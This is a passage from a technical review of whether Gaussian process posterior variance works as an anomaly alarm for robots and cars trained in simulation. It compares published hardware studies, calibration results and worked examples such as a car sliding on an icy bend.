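Zheng, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Bayesian Gaussian Process Classification for Cancer Histopathology*, trained a sparse GP to detect tumour in small images of tissue, but it was badly calibrated at a new site. They trained it on 302,000 images from three hospitals and tested it on 85,000 from another, where tissue preparation, stains and scanners may differ.

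Both of their GPs used features from the same frozen neural network. One was a sparse variational GP with 512 inducing points. The other sampled its posterior by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which is slower but doesn't force the posterior to be Gaussian. The table gives their results at the unseen hospital. Expected calibration error is the average gap between predicted probability and observed frequency, so if 80 per cent of the images with a predicted probability of 0.9 contained tumour, their gap would be 0.1.

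| Measure | Sparse variational GP | Sampled GP |
|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0.173 | 0.021 |
| Tumour images missed | 30.4% | 3.1% |
| Accuracy | 84.8% | 97.3% |
| AUROC, tumour against healthy | 0.994 | 0.992 |

The last row shows that, after the move to a new hospital, the sparse GP still ranked the images almost perfectly, slightly better than the sampled one. But its probabilities were so far off that the usual threshold of 0.5 missed nearly a third of the tumours.

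Variational inference may not be the main cause. Zheng and colleagues note that the two GPs also differed in their inducing points and in how their kernel hyperparameters were set, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of inference. On a separate benchmark without the hospital shift, the calibration errors were 0.087 and 0.049. This is consistent with the shift having made the sparse GP's problem worse, although Zheng and colleagues caution against reading the change between data sets as a direct measure of that effect.

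In the study, two GPs used the same features and ranked cases about equally well, but their calibration error at a new site differed eightfold. The same could well happen on a robot. The numbers themselves don't carry over, because the GPs predicted probabilities of tumour and nobody used their posterior variance to flag anomalies. The feature network was also trained on about 40 million histopathology images, while a robot's network may have been trained on data from only one simulator. And the new hospital mainly changed how tissue looked, whereas a real robot often responds to a command differently from the simulated one.

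### Wrong hyperparameters

A GP with exact inference on raw inputs can still have the wrong variance if its hyperparameters don't suit the function. Ravi and colleagues note that choosing hyperparameters by maximum likelihood often gives acceptable predictions but a variance that is too low. *Uniform Error and Posterior Variance Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche, 2021) gives a similar warning, particularly for regions with few training points.

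Suppose the real function varies with a length-scale of 1, but an engineer fits a length-scale of 3 to a simulator that omits the sharper effects of friction. Even if the single training measurement at $x=0$ came from the real machine, the posterior variance at $x=1$ would be 0.11, while the expected squared error would be 0.75. A three-standard-deviation rule would flag about 23 per cent of normal measurements at $x=1$, instead of the less than 0.3 per cent it would flag if the variance were correct.

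Lederer and colleagues suggest using physical knowledge in the fit. With a squared-exponential kernel, the largest plausible output depends mainly on $\sigma_f$, and the steepest plausible slope depends mainly on $\sigma_f/\ell$. An engineer who knows roughly how fast a joint's friction can change with speed could therefore rule out length-scales that are too long. The predictions may fit the training data slightly less well, but the variance is more likely to be right where data are sparse.

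An error in the variance matters more for some tests than for others. The table applies when the predicted mean is correct and the predictive variance is too small by the same factor everywhere.

| True variance divided by stated variance | False alarms, nominal 5% two-sided test | False alarms, three-standard-deviation rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 17% | 3% |
| 4 | 33% | 13% |

These rates are per measurement. If a model understates the variance fourfold, its standard deviation is half the true one, so the usual limit of 1.96 standard deviations is only 0.98 true standard deviations. A uniform error like this doesn't change how residuals rank, but an error that varies between inputs, like the one from the length-scale, does.

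Errors in the variance add up in tests that combine many measurements. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (Choi, 2026) tests whether incoming measurements support a proposed correction to a GP for a new environment. At each measurement, the test multiplies a running score by the ratio of the corrected model's predicted probability density to the original GP's, and it rejects the original GP when the score exceeds 20. If the original GP's predictions are calibrated, the probability of ever rejecting it is at most 5 per cent.

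This kind of guarantee would suit a robot's monitor, which runs for many steps. But Choi also simulated measurements whose true variance was larger than the GP's stated variance. The false-alarm rate per run rose from 3.2 per cent when the stated variance was correct to 36.45 per cent when the true variance was twice as large, and 90.65 per cent when it was four times as large. These rates are higher than those in the table because every new measurement is another chance to cross the limit. Overstating the variance made the test conservative.

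### What a uniform error bound requires

Some GP theory gives guarantees on the prediction error instead of assuming that the usual intervals are right. Lederer and colleagues prove a bound that holds at every input in a region at once, with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$|f(x)-m(x)|\le\sqrt{\beta}\,\sqrt{v(x)}+\gamma,\qquad \beta=2\log\frac{M}{\delta}$$

The proof covers the region with a grid of $M$ points, fine enough that every input lies within a distance $\tau$ of a grid point. Because the posterior is Gaussian, the error at each grid point exceeds $\sqrt\beta$ standard deviations with probability at most $\delta/M$. The probability that this happens anywhere on the grid is therefore at most $\delta$. The remaining term, $\gamma$, accounts for how much the function, the mean and the variance can change between an input and the nearest grid point, and it shrinks to zero as the grid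 gets finer.

Covering all input values requires a wider interval. For one input with a range of 10, a spacing of 0.001 and $\delta=0.01$, $\sqrt\beta$ is 5.1. For ten inputs with the same range, it can be as high as 14.2 under Lederer and colleagues' simple formula for $M$. A monitor with intervals this wide would miss many faults.

The table lists what the theorem assumes, explicitly or through its setup, and whether simulator data can support it on the real machine.

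| Assumption | In the simulator | Can simulator data support it on the machine? |
|---|---|---|
| The training measurements come from the same function that the bound is about | True by construction | No, because the machine's dynamics differ |
| That function is a random draw from the GP's prior | Partly testable on held-out simulated data | Only for effects that the simulator includes |
| The function has a known maximum slope | Can be estimated | Only partly, since real contact and friction may be steeper |
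| Measurement noise is independent and Gaussian, with known variance | Can be true by design | No, this needs recordings from the real sensors |
| Inputs are measured exactly | Can be true by design | No |
| Inputs stay within a bounded region | True if the simulator enforces limits | Not by themselves, but joint and speed limits often can |
| The kernel is continuous and the posterior is exact | Depends on the model | Doesn't depend on the machine, but sparse GPs violate it everywhere |

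The problem in the first row is the most serious. If the real function differs from the simulated one by at most $\Delta$ at any input, the bound can still apply to the real machine with $\Delta$ added to its right-hand side. But $\Delta$ is the simulator's error, which cannot be measured from simulator data alone.

If the posterior standard deviation of the predicted torque is 0.1 N m, $\sqrt\beta$ is 5.1 and $\gamma$ is negligible, the original bound allows an error of 0.51 N m. Holding the real 150 g plate from the previous section requires 0.68 N m more torque than the simulator predicts, so a healthy arm would probably exceed the bound as soon as it picked the plate up.

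## What have anomaly detectors done on real robots?

Only hardware tests can show how often a detector raises false alarms on a healthy robot. Four GP studies report results from physical robots. None used the posterior variance alone as its alarm, and only one trained its GP partly in a simulator.

In *Out of Distribution Detection via Domain-Informed Gaussian Process State Space Models*, Marco, Morley and Tomlin (2023) monitored a four-legged robot walking in circles while rocks, a rope or pokes with a pole disturbed it. In *Anomaly Detection for Insertion Tasks in Robotic Assembly Using Gaussian Process Models*, Romeres, Jha and colleagues (2019) tested their method on an industrial arm that plugs electrical connectors together. In *ILeSiA*, Vanc, Franzese and colleagues (2025) used a camera on a robot arm to spot a missing peg, a door in the wrong position or a human hand in the way.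 In *Failure Prediction from Limited Hardware Demonstrations*, Parashar, Garg and colleagues (2024) tried to predict failures before a run started, for an arm that pushes a T-shaped block and for a small racing car.

| Study | Training data | Score behind the alarm | Real tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marco and colleagues | 10 minutes of real walking | Squared error of sampled predictions, a mix of residual and variance | Walks in four conditions | Flagged 1.8% of undisturbed steps and 64 to 79% of steps in the disturbed walks |
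| Romeres and colleagues | 400 real insertions | Share of force readings too far from the prediction | 100 normal and 600 faulty insertions | No errors, at a threshold chosen on the test data |
| Vanc and colleagues | 3 real demonstrations and 18 real executions | Predicted risk plus posterior standard deviation | 90 executions with known kinds of fault, 30 with new kinds | For opening a door, all faults detected and one false alarm |
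| Parashar and colleagues | Simulation plus 20 real runs (arm) or 30 (car) | Predicted risk only | 20 runs per robot | Arm: 8 of 9 failures predicted, 2 of 11 successes flagged. Car: all 20 outcomes correct |

### What the scores measured

Marco and colleagues' GP predicts the robot's position and heading a tenth of a second ahead, from its current position, its heading and the commanded speeds. To compute a score, they draw 20 functions from the posterior and use each one to predict the next three seconds. They then measure the squared distance between these predictions and the robot's actual path. For a single predicted quantity, the average over many draws is

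$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat x-\tilde x)^2\big]=(\hat x-m)^2+V.$$

Here $\hat x$ is the measured value, $\tilde x$ is a sampled prediction, and $m$ and $V$ are the mean and variance of the sampled predictions. The score is therefore the squared prediction error plus $V$. The variance $V$ includes the posterior variance, the noise and, after the first step, the uncertainty about where the robot will be by then.

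| Situation | Error | Variance $V$ | Sampled squared error | Standardised residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprising outcome, familiar state | 1 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 10 |
| Correct prediction, unfamiliar state | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Surprising outcome, unfamiliar state | 1 | 1 | 2.00 | 1 |

A surprising outcome in a familiar state scores almost the same as a correct prediction in an unfamiliar one, so an engineer cannot tell from the score which happened. However, a large variance cannot hide an error, because it raises the sampled squared error even though it lowers the standardised residual. The score also needs three seconds of outcomes, so it cannot provide a warning as early as a pure variance alarm could.

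Marco and colleagues report only the sum, so it is hard to guess how well the variance would have detected anomalies by itself. The rope pulled the robot off its usual circle, to positions it had not visited in training, so the variance and the error probably both rose. On the rocks, the robot was mostly in familiar positions, so most of the rise in the sum probably came from the error.

Vanc and colleagues come closer to a variance alarm. An autoencoder, a network trained to compress images and reconstruct them, reduces each camera image to 12 numbers. The GP takes these numbers and the robot's progress through the task, and predicts a risk between 0 (safe) and 1 (risky) from a person's labels. The score is

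$$r=m+\sqrt{v},$$

limited to the range from 0 to 1, and the robot stops when $r$ exceeds 0.5. An image that resembles a labelled fault has a mean near 1. An image that resembles nothing in the training data has a mean near 0, so only the posterior standard deviation can trigger the alarm.

When a hand appeared in the image, the GP's standard deviation rose sharply and triggered the alarm. After training on a single video, the detector missed the familiar kinds of fault but still flagged hands. An ordinary neural network without an uncertainty estimate did not reliably recognise hands or loose cables as risky. This is decent evidence that a GP's posterior variance can detect something visibly new on a real robot. It provides little evidence about transfer, though, because the training and test images came from the same camera in the same laboratory, with steady lighting.

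The results for familiar faults may be a little optimistic, because Vanc and colleagues trained the autoencoder on all executions without novel faults, apparently including the test executions with familiar ones.

They also had a problem with hyperparameters. If every training image was safe, the GP classified every image as safe, including images unlike any in the training set. A likely reason is that all the training outputs were then 0, so the best-fitting prior variance was close to zero and the standard deviation could never reach 0.5. To fix this, they added a plain black image and a plain white image to the training set, both labelled risky.

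### When everything looks unfamiliar

An alarm can also fail by firing almost all the time. Marco and colleagues compared their GP with one that had the same training data but used a standard Matérn kernel, which allows rougher functions than the squared-exponential kernel. The table shows the share of time steps that each GP flagged.

| Kernel | Undisturbed walking | Rope | Rocks | Pokes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
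| Informed | 1.8% | 66.7% | 64.4% | 79.0% |
| Matérn | 87% | 92.5% | 98.7% | 97.3% |

The Matérn kernel's alarm is useless here, since it flags 87 per cent of undisturbed steps.

The informed kernel models the robot's dynamics as a weighted sum of 1,500 cosine waves. Marco and colleagues fit the waves' frequencies, phases and typical weights to data from a nominal model, which could be a simulator or textbook equations. The GP then represents the remaining uncertainty about the weights. For the quadruped, they used the ten minutes of real walking as the nominal model, so the experiment doesn't test a kernel informed by a simulator.

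Such a kernel might make the variance less useful after transfer. Marco and colleagues set the prior variance of each weight in proportion to the wave's size in the nominal model, so the weight of a wave that is tiny in the simulator has almost no prior variance. If friction on the real robot made that wave important, the prediction would be wrong but the posterior variance would stay low. The waves also extend over all inputs, so enough data from one place can determine their weights and make the variance low in places the robot has never visited. A residual would still reveal the error in both cases.

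The percentages in the disturbed conditions are not detection rates, because the rope was sometimes slack and the rocks covered only part of the circle, so even a perfect detector would not have flagged every step. In undisturbed walking, 1.8 per cent is still about 11 flagged steps per minute at ten steps per second. Marco and colleagues describe this walking as data that the standard GP was trained on, so the figure could be higher on a new walk. They also scaled the scores after the experiment, before applying a threshold of 0.5, using data from all four conditions, which an engineer with data only from normal walking could not do.

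Vanc and colleagues found a related problem when they varied how many numbers the autoencoder used for each image. With more than 16, the fitted length-scales became so short that the uncertainty was uniformly high, even for images very similar to the training data. With 16 or fewer, the uncertainty stayed low for familiar images. This agrees with the earlier calculations about distance in many channels, although here the cause was short length-scales rather than sensor noise.

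Using fewer numbers can lose detail. With 12, the autoencoder often blurred features such as the peg's rotation, while 48 or 64 preserved more of them. Compression can also make a normal scene look faulty. In one test, the reconstructed image left out a peg that was there, and the detector raised a false alarm.

### Faults at familiar inputs

The GP of Romeres and colleagues predicts vertical force from a single input, the height of the connector above its socket. Normal and misaligned insertions pass through the same heights, so the posterior variance is the same for both. An alarm based on that variance could not distinguish them, but one based on the residual worked very well.

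The detector counts the force readings that fall more than 3.29 predicted standard deviations from the mean and flags an insertion if it has too many of them. The range within that distance should include 99.9 per cent of normal readings. The training data were every tenth run from an unbroken series of 4,000 normal insertions, and the test data came from another day. The faulty insertions started up to 6 mm to the side or tilted by up to 4 degrees.

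Two versions of the GP separated all 700 test insertions correctly. One let the noise level vary with height, and the other combined five local GPs. The paper is inconsistent about a standard GP with constant noise. According to the text, no threshold separated the two groups perfectly, but according to a figure caption, the standard GP's curve overlaps with those of the better versions. Either way, the standard GP's interval was too wide early in the insertion, where the force varies little.

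This perfect score should be treated with some caution because Romeres and colleagues used the test results to choose the threshold. Even without that problem, zero false alarms in 100 normal insertions is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3 per cent. At 3 per cent, 4,000 normal insertions would produce about 120 unnecessary stops.

The study also shows drift that isn't a fault. Readings near the end of the insertion differed by 16 N over the series because the force sensor drifted. Under some conditions, a second drift began only when the connectors touched. Romeres and colleagues ruled out worn connectors, slipping clamps and several other explanations. Parts of the arm had heated to 39 °C in a 20 °C room and expanded, which moved the gripper slightly and increased friction between the connectors.

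They handled the drift by including runs from the beginning and end of the series in the training data, so the interval covered the whole range of normal forces. The detector could still catch these misalignments, but smaller faults can go undetected with a wider interval. Romeres and colleagues suggest predicting each insertion from the previous normal one instead, which would allow a narrower interval.

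Parashar and colleagues give a more direct warning about simulator data. Their GP predicts risk from the block's starting position for the arm, and from the path's width and the target speed for the car. They ran each simulator at 900 evenly spaced settings for every noise level, then compared a GP trained only on simulated runs with one trained on both simulated and real runs.

| GP training data | Arm: failures predicted | Arm: successes flagged | Car: failures predicted | Car: successes flagged |
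|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation only | 1 of 9 | 1 of 11 | 36% | 0% |
| Simulation and real runs | 8 of 9 | 2 of 11 | 100% | 0% |

(The counts for the arm are the only ones that fit the published percentages and the total of 20 runs.)

The arm's simulator left out the limits of the arm's reach, and the car's simulator left out sideways slip at high speed. These omissions caused failures at settings that the simulators had covered thoroughly. A GP trained on such a dense grid would probably have had low posterior variance at most of the failures it missed. This is an inference, because Parashar and colleagues used only the predicted mean.

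Each additional real run used the setting farthest from the earlier tests among those the current GP predicted to be safe. This is close to choosing the setting where a GP trained only on the real runs would be most uncertain. So variance may be useful for planning tests, even where it is a poor signal of anomalies.

### From simulation to a humanoid

The closest real test of a simulator-trained monitor did not use a GP. Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2026), in *RAPT*, trained a recurrent neural network on normal movements of a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid, then ran it on the physical robot 50 times per second. The network compresses the recent history of the robot's joint and body sensors and reconstructs the current readings. For each channel $i$ it gives a mean $\mu_i$ and a variance $\sigma_i^2$, and the score is the negative log-likelihood,

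$$\ell_i=\frac{(o_i-\mu_i)^2}{2\sigma_i^2}+\frac12\log\sigma_i^2+\text{constant},$$

where $o_i$ is the reading. The first term is half the squared standardised residual. The variance describes how much a channel normally fluctuates, not how far the input lies from the training data. RAPT is therefore much closer to a residual alarm than to a posterior-variance alarm.

For the hardware test, Munn and colleagues set thresholds from data recorded on the real robot instead of using thresholds from the simulator. They recorded three normal one-minute runs and set each channel's threshold to its highest score plus a margin of five standard deviations. A second alarm compares the average over all channels with its own threshold. They also tried adding a simple range detector, which flags readings outside the normal bounds.

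The test had 15 normal runs and 63 anomalous runs. The anomalies included collisions, pushes, extra loads, motor failures, delays and sensor noise. Munn and colleagues also tried three general-purpose anomaly detectors on the recorded data.

| Detector | Anomalous runs detected, of 63 | Normal runs flagged, of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| RAPT with range detector | 56 | 1 |
| RAPT alone | 54 | 1 |
| LSTM-VAE | 18 | 2 |
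| Deep SVDD | 18 | 9 |
| Isolation Forest | 16 | 2 |

A model that had learned normal behaviour only in simulation detected 89 per cent of the anomalous runs after three minutes of calibration. The other detectors, trained on the same data, caught fewer than a third, so neither the simulated data nor the calibration was enough by itself.

The false-alarm rate is much less certain than the detection rate. One false alarm in 15 runs is 6.7 per cent, with an exact 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.2 to 32 per cent, while the interval for the detection rate is 78 to 95 per cent. It would take about 600 normal runs without a false alarm to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the false-alarm rate is at most 0.5 per cent.

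A rate per run is also hard to interpret when runs last between one and ten minutes. The only false alarm came during a deliberately difficult ten-minute run, which has 30,000 time steps to the calibration data's 9,000. If the steps were independent and similarly distributed, a run of that length would have a 77 per cent chance of exceeding a given channel's calibration maximum at least once, so the extra margin matters a lot. Half of the longer runs took place the day after calibration, which is some evidence that the thresholds last at least that long. However, the test used only one robot and does not show what months of wear would do.

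Milder anomalies, which let the robot keep moving, were probably harder to detect. Safety stops had ended many of the anomalous runs before they were long enough for another detector, PatchAD, to use. On the 27 runs that were long enough, RAPT with the range detector caught 75 per cent of the anomalies. The percentages for this subset fit 12 anomalous runs and all 15 normal ones. RAPT would then have detected 9 of those 12 anomalies, compared with 47 of the 51 in the shorter runs.

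The hardware results also don't show how thresholds set in the simulator would have performed. Munn and colleagues recommend such thresholds for finding differences between the simulator and the robot, and thresholds calibrated on the real robot for detecting new problems. That advice makes sense only if the differences are large enough to show up during normal operation.

### From AUROC to few false alarms

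Munn and colleagues' simulated tests show how misleading the AUROC can be. They compared the detectors on walking at a commanded speed, performing two dances, and throwing. The table gives each detector's average AUROC and its detection rate when 0.5 per cent of normal episodes caused an alarm.

| Detector | AUROC | Detection rate, detector alone | Detection rate, with range detector |
|---|---|---|---|
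| RAPT | 0.92 | 75% | 72% |
| LSTM-VAE | 0.77 | 32% | 38% |
| PatchAD | 0.73 | 18% | 16% |
| Isolation Forest | 0.69 | 18% | 34% |
| Deep SVDD | 0.67 | 14% | 34% |

AUROC averages a detector's performance over all possible thresholds, most of which would cause far too many false alarms. At a strict threshold, a detector catches only the anomalies that score higher than almost every normal episode. Two detectors with the same AUROC can differ greatly in how many they catch at such a threshold.

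Detectors with the same AUROC can have very different detection rates at a low false-alarm rate. The LSTM-VAE, for example, has an AUROC of 0.77. If the scores of normal and anomalous episodes followed two equally wide bell curves, a detector with that AUROC would catch only about 6 per cent of anomalies at a 0.5 per cent false-alarm rate. If instead 54 per cent of the anomalies scored higher than any normal episode and the rest were indistinguishable from normal, the AUROC would still be 0.77, but the detection rate would be 54 per cent. The LSTM-VAE's actual detection rates, 32 and 38 per cent, lie between these two values. PolicyGuard's detection rate at a low false-alarm rate likewise can't be determined from its AUROC of about 0.86 per step in simulation.

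In the simulated tests, using the highest score of any channel instead of the average improved RAPT's detection rate by 14.3 per cent. If only one joint behaves strangely, an average mostly reflects the normal ones. The posterior variance of a GP that takes all channels as input has a similar weakness, but an alarm based on it cannot easily use the highest channel score because the GP gives only one variance for the whole input. A GP that predicts each channel separately would give one residual per channel, and an engineer could set a threshold for each.

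### New situations that the robot can handle

Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) point out in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* that detectors of unfamiliar observations raise alarms even when the policy can cope with the change. Posterior variance has the same problem, because it measures how unfamiliar an input is, not whether the policy can handle it.

Their own detector, FIPER, raises an alarm only if two scores are high at the same time. The first measures how unfamiliar the recent observations are. A small network is trained to imitate a fixed random network on observations from successful runs, and its error grows on unfamiliar ones. The second score measures the uncertainty of the robot's planned actions. It uses entropy instead of variance because variance can be large even when each possible action is clear and sensible, such as when the robot can pass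 an obstacle on either side.

Requiring both warnings never produces more false alarms than using either score alone, but it can miss failures that one score would detect. FIPER needs only a few successful runs to set its thresholds by conformal prediction. Römer and colleagues report that it was more accurate than earlier methods across five simulated and real environments.

The distinction between novelty and failure matters more for much larger policies. A generalist robot policy is a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements for many tasks, and it may work well with objects it has never seen. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026) monitors such policies with an ensemble of networks, which tend to disagree where the training data don't determine the right action. This disagreement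 plays much the same role as a GP's posterior variance.

The policies generate an action by starting with random noise and moving it gradually towards a usable action. At each stage $s$, from 0 to 1, a network computes the direction and speed of the movement. Römer and colleagues compare these velocities, $u_s^1$ and $u_s^2$, between two networks and prove that, under certain regularity conditions,

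$$D=\int_0^1\frac{s}{1-s}\,\mathbb{E}\big[|u_s^1-u_s^2|^2\big]\,ds.$$

Here $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The expectation is over the first network's partly generated actions. Differences near the end of generation count most, with a weight of 1 at $s=0.5$ and 9 at $s=0.9$. In the real-robot test, they fine-tuned two copies of a pretrained policy on the same data in different orders, then added up the differences between the copies at four stages.

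The tests used a real arm that stacked bowls, placed a bowl on a plate and put a toy brick in a drawer. Added background objects, such as fruit or a pan, created unfamiliar scenes. The thresholds came from 10 successful real runs per task. The ensemble's balanced accuracy (the average of the detection rate and the share of successful runs that cause no alarm) was 0.73, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

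The ensemble flagged 19 per cent of successful runs, while two detectors of unfamiliar observations flagged 42 and 46 per cent. These rates probably combine simulated and real runs. If so, they imply that the ensemble detected about 63 per cent of failures and the better of the other two about 70 per cent, so the ensemble's advantage would come entirely from fewer false alarms. If every flag stopped the run, the ensemble would still stop about one successful run in five.

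Increasing the ensemble to four networks raised balanced accuracy on the real arm to 0.78, but it also raised the extra computing time per decision from 89 to 251 milliseconds. Two methods that needed no extra training scored 0.43 and 0.54, which is around chance. They were FIPER's action entropy, used by itself, and STAC. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes STAC as a test of whether successive action plans agree where they overlap. Methods that rely on a single policy's actions can fail when that policy is consistently wrong.

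Disagreement between policies can also miss failures, because it depends on what the robot observes before it acts. Römer and colleagues warn that a scene may look simple but involve difficult contact between objects, so the networks in the ensemble could agree on an action that doesn't work. Similarly, a GP's posterior variance stays low when the dynamics shift at a familiar input.

Detectors that predict the next state from the current state and action can respond to such a change. Munn and colleagues cite probabilistic dynamics models by Haider and colleagues (2023) and transition estimates by Prashant and colleagues (2025) as examples. They note that such methods can detect mechanical changes as well as changes in the surroundings. In their simulated comparison, though, predicting the next readings worked best only for walking at a commanded speed. Reconstructing the current readings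 from the robot's recent history worked better for the dances and throwing.

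## What is known from autonomous driving?

Autonomous driving researchers have used GPs mostly to predict how a car moves, and less often to judge whether a camera image is unfamiliar. The motion models have run on physical cars, including a full-sized one, but as part of the controller, not to detect anomalies. The work on camera images is closer to anomaly detection, but much of it measures uncertainty without GPs, so it is only indirect evidence about them.

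### Correcting a physics model of the car

Tyres are the hard part of modelling a car, especially near the limit of grip, where they slip and steering harder no longer turns the car proportionally faster. A common remedy is to keep a simple physics model $f$ and let a GP learn its error $g$ from driving data:

$$x_{k+1}=f(x_k,u_k)+g(x_k,u_k)+\text{noise}$$

Here $x_k$ is the car's state at step $k$ and $u_k$ is the steering and motor command. The controllers in this section mostly use the result in model predictive control, which repeatedly plans a short stretch of driving, carries out the first step and plans again.

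Hewing, Liniger and Zeilinger (2017) tested a GP-based model predictive controller for miniature race cars in simulation, in *Cautious NMPC with Gaussian Process Dynamics for Autonomous Miniature Race Cars*. Hewing, Kabzan and Zeilinger (2017) ran a later version on physical miniature cars, 50 times per second, in *Cautious Model Predictive Control using Gaussian Process Regression*. They first drove with the physics model alone, which was poorly tuned and led to small collisions with the track's edge. After they trained a GP on 325 data points from those laps, the average lap time fell from 10.32 to 9.61 seconds, and the average error in predicting the next state fell by more than half.

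The GP's variance also had a job in this controller. It made the car plan for a narrower track wherever its future position was uncertain:

$$\tilde r=r-\sqrt{c}\,s$$

The half-width of the real track is $r$, the half-width available to the planner is $\tilde r$, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the predicted position in its most uncertain direction. The constant $c$ sets how cautious the car is.

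*L4acados* (2024), a software package for controllers of this kind, includes a similar experiment that helps separate the effect of the variance from that of the prediction. In simulation, the controller used a physics model that overestimated grip and assumed rear-wheel drive, although the car had four-wheel drive.

| Model used by the controller | Laps in 100 seconds | Left the track |
|---|---|---|
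| Correct physics model | 20.3 | No |
| Wrong physics model | 20.4 | Yes |
| Wrong physics model and GP without data | 15.7 | No |
| Wrong physics model and GP with 400 data points | 19.4 | No |

A GP without data predicts a correction of zero, so the third controller makes the same mistakes as the second on average. It stayed on the track only because of the extra margin. However, a GP without data has the same variance at every input, so a fixed safety margin might have worked about as well. Adding data then let the car drive faster without leaving the track. A real 1:24-scale car behaved similarly, keeping close to the centre line at first and driving more aggressively once the GP had data.

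The same controller also drove a full-sized research vehicle through a double lane change at 30 km/h. With a GP trained on 136 data points, the vehicle followed the path more accurately and steered less abruptly than with the physics model alone.

More recent work uses the GP's prediction but not its variance. In *MAP2*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse GP to correct the steering of a 1:10-scale car. At the highest speed tested, the correction reduced the average distance from the intended line by 26 per cent on one track and 7 per cent on the other. At the lowest speed, it made the car slightly less accurate on one track. *Learning-based model predictive control with moving horizon state estimation for autonomous racing* (2025) also adds a GP to a racing controller, but leaves experimental validation to future work.

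### Did the variance match the real errors?

Better control is weak evidence that the variance is right. If the variance is too large, the car drives more cautiously than it needs to. If it is too small, the car may still stay on the track because the prediction has improved or because the engineer has added another safety margin.

| Test on a physical car | Use of the variance | Comparison with real errors |
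|---|---|---|
| Hewing and colleagues, miniature car | Narrows the planned track | Plot of one quantity over one lap |
| *L4acados*, 1:24-scale car | Narrows the planned track | No coverage rate |
| *L4acados*, full-sized vehicle | Narrows the planned path | No coverage rate |
| Huang and colleagues, 1:10-scale car | None | None |

Hewing and colleagues plotted the error in the yaw rate (how fast the car turns about its vertical axis) with the GP's band of two standard deviations and judged that the two matched well, but they don't report how many errors fell outside the band. A lap has about 480 time steps, so about 22 errors would fall outside a band of the right width, and about 48 would fall outside one that covered only 90 per cent of them. That difference is hard to see in a plot of a rapidly changing signal.

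They set $c$ to 1, a margin of one standard deviation, which makes the driving results even less informative about the variance. Under the GP's Gaussian approximation, the car's position would fall within that margin of the plan only 39 to 68 per cent of the time, depending on how the uncertainty is divided between the two directions. A 95 per cent margin would be up to 2.4 times as wide. They also applied the margin to only the first 20 of the 30 planned steps, to keep the controller from being too conservative. These are sensible engineering choices, but they mean that the car's safe laps don't test a 95 per cent interval. Scampicchio and colleagues note that a similar multiplier in theoretical error bounds is typically chosen by heuristics too.

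For the full-sized vehicle, which had a nominal 95 per cent margin, *L4acados* reports that the predicted intervals mostly stayed inside the permitted path. This result describes the plan and does not measure how often the vehicle's later position fell inside the intervals.

Even a perfect count would not have shown how GP variance behaves after sim-to-real transfer, because the GPs in these hardware tests learned from real driving, usually by the same car on the same course.

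The GP in one of these controllers may also use an approximation that is unsuitable for monitoring. Hewing and colleagues used only 10 inducing points and repositioned them along the latest planned route at every step. This keeps the sparse GP accurate where the controller needs it, but away from the plan its variance returns to the prior variance, even in states that the car has visited many times. If another car bumped it off course, the variance would rise even if the training data covered its new state.

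One of the GPs that *L4acados* tested in simulation also had 10 moving inducing points, but it used a different approximation, subset of regressors. Its variance falls towards zero away from the inducing points, as with the optional approximation in EDGE's code, which would make it useless as an anomaly signal. The car still completed the same 19.4 laps as with an exact GP. A controller evaluates the GP close to its own plan, where both approximations work, so we cannot infer from good lap times how the variance would behave in an emergency.

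### The same bend on an icy road

A car that turns into an icy bend shows most clearly why a variance alarm and a residual alarm need separate tests. Suppose a car travels at 15 m/s (54 km/h) with its front wheels turned by 0.05 radians, or about 3 degrees. Its wheelbase, the distance between the axles, is 2.7 m. Without slip, the yaw rate would be

$$\frac{15\times 0.05}{2.7}=0.28\ \text{radians per second}.$$

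Grip limits the car's sustained yaw rate to $\mu g/v$, where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient, $g$ is gravitational acceleration and $v$ is the speed. On dry asphalt, with $\mu=0.9$, the limit is 0.59 rad/s, so the car can take the bend easily. On ice, with $\mu=0.15$, the limit is 0.10 rad/s and the car runs wide.

Suppose a GP corrects this simple model and takes only speed and steering angle as inputs. It was trained on data from many dry bends, so its posterior standard deviation is 0.005 radians per second at familiar inputs and rises to the prior value of 0.1 at unfamiliar ones. The measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.02.

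| Situation | Predicted yaw rate | Actual yaw rate | Posterior standard deviation | Standardised residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar bend, dry road | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.005 | 0 |
| Same bend, ice | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.005 | −8.7 |
| Slight steering (0.01 radians), ice | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.005 | 0 |
| Hard swerve never seen in training, dry road | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.1 | −1.0 |

When the car slides on the ice, the residual is far beyond three standard deviations, but the posterior variance does not change, so an alarm on the variance does not go off. During the swerve, the variance is at its maximum and the residual is small. In this example, the variance alarm would stop the car during the swerve, when it was under control, but not on the ice, when it was leaving the road.

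The third row shows a limit of the residual. A car that barely steers needs little grip, so in this simplified model it turns on ice just as it does on asphalt. The residual can reveal the ice only when the car needs more grip than the road can provide, which may be too late.

Real controllers often give the GP more inputs, which can change the result. In the racing controllers of Hewing and colleagues and of Huang and colleagues, the inputs include the current yaw rate as well as the steering. Once the car has started to slide, its wheels are turned sharply but its yaw rate is low, a combination that never occurs in a steady dry bend. If the yaw rate has a length-scale of 0.1 radians per second, the combination on ice is 1.8 length-scales from the one on a dry road, and the variance could reach about 96 per cent of the prior variance. The variance alarm would then fire shortly after the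 residual alarm.

But the same combination also occurs briefly at the start of every dry bend, after the driver has turned the wheels and before the car responds. If the training data contain many such moments, the variance may stay low on ice. So an engineer cannot tell from the type of model alone whether its variance would rise on ice.

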